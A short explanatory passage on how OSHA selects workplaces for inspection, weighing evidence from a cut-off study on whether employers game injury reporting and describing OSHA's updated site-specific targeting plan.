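The simulations also assume that employers wouldn't react to a new way of choosing which workplaces to inspect. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs for the lists. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected. The study found no sign that employers were gaming the rule by reporting injury rates just below a cut-off. Uninspected workplaces just above a cut-off also didn't go on to have fewer injuries than those just below.

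This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. At the higher cut-off, the comparison is compatible with a fall in injuries of up to about 11%, which is more than the effect of an inspection itself. Employers also had little chance to react, because OSHA didn't tell them they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year. A fixed, published rule could have had quite different effects.

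OSHA's current approach makes it harder for employers to avoid inspection by reporting few injuries or not reporting at all. According to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect*, the agency now selects workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but also some with low rates and a random sample of those that submitted no data.
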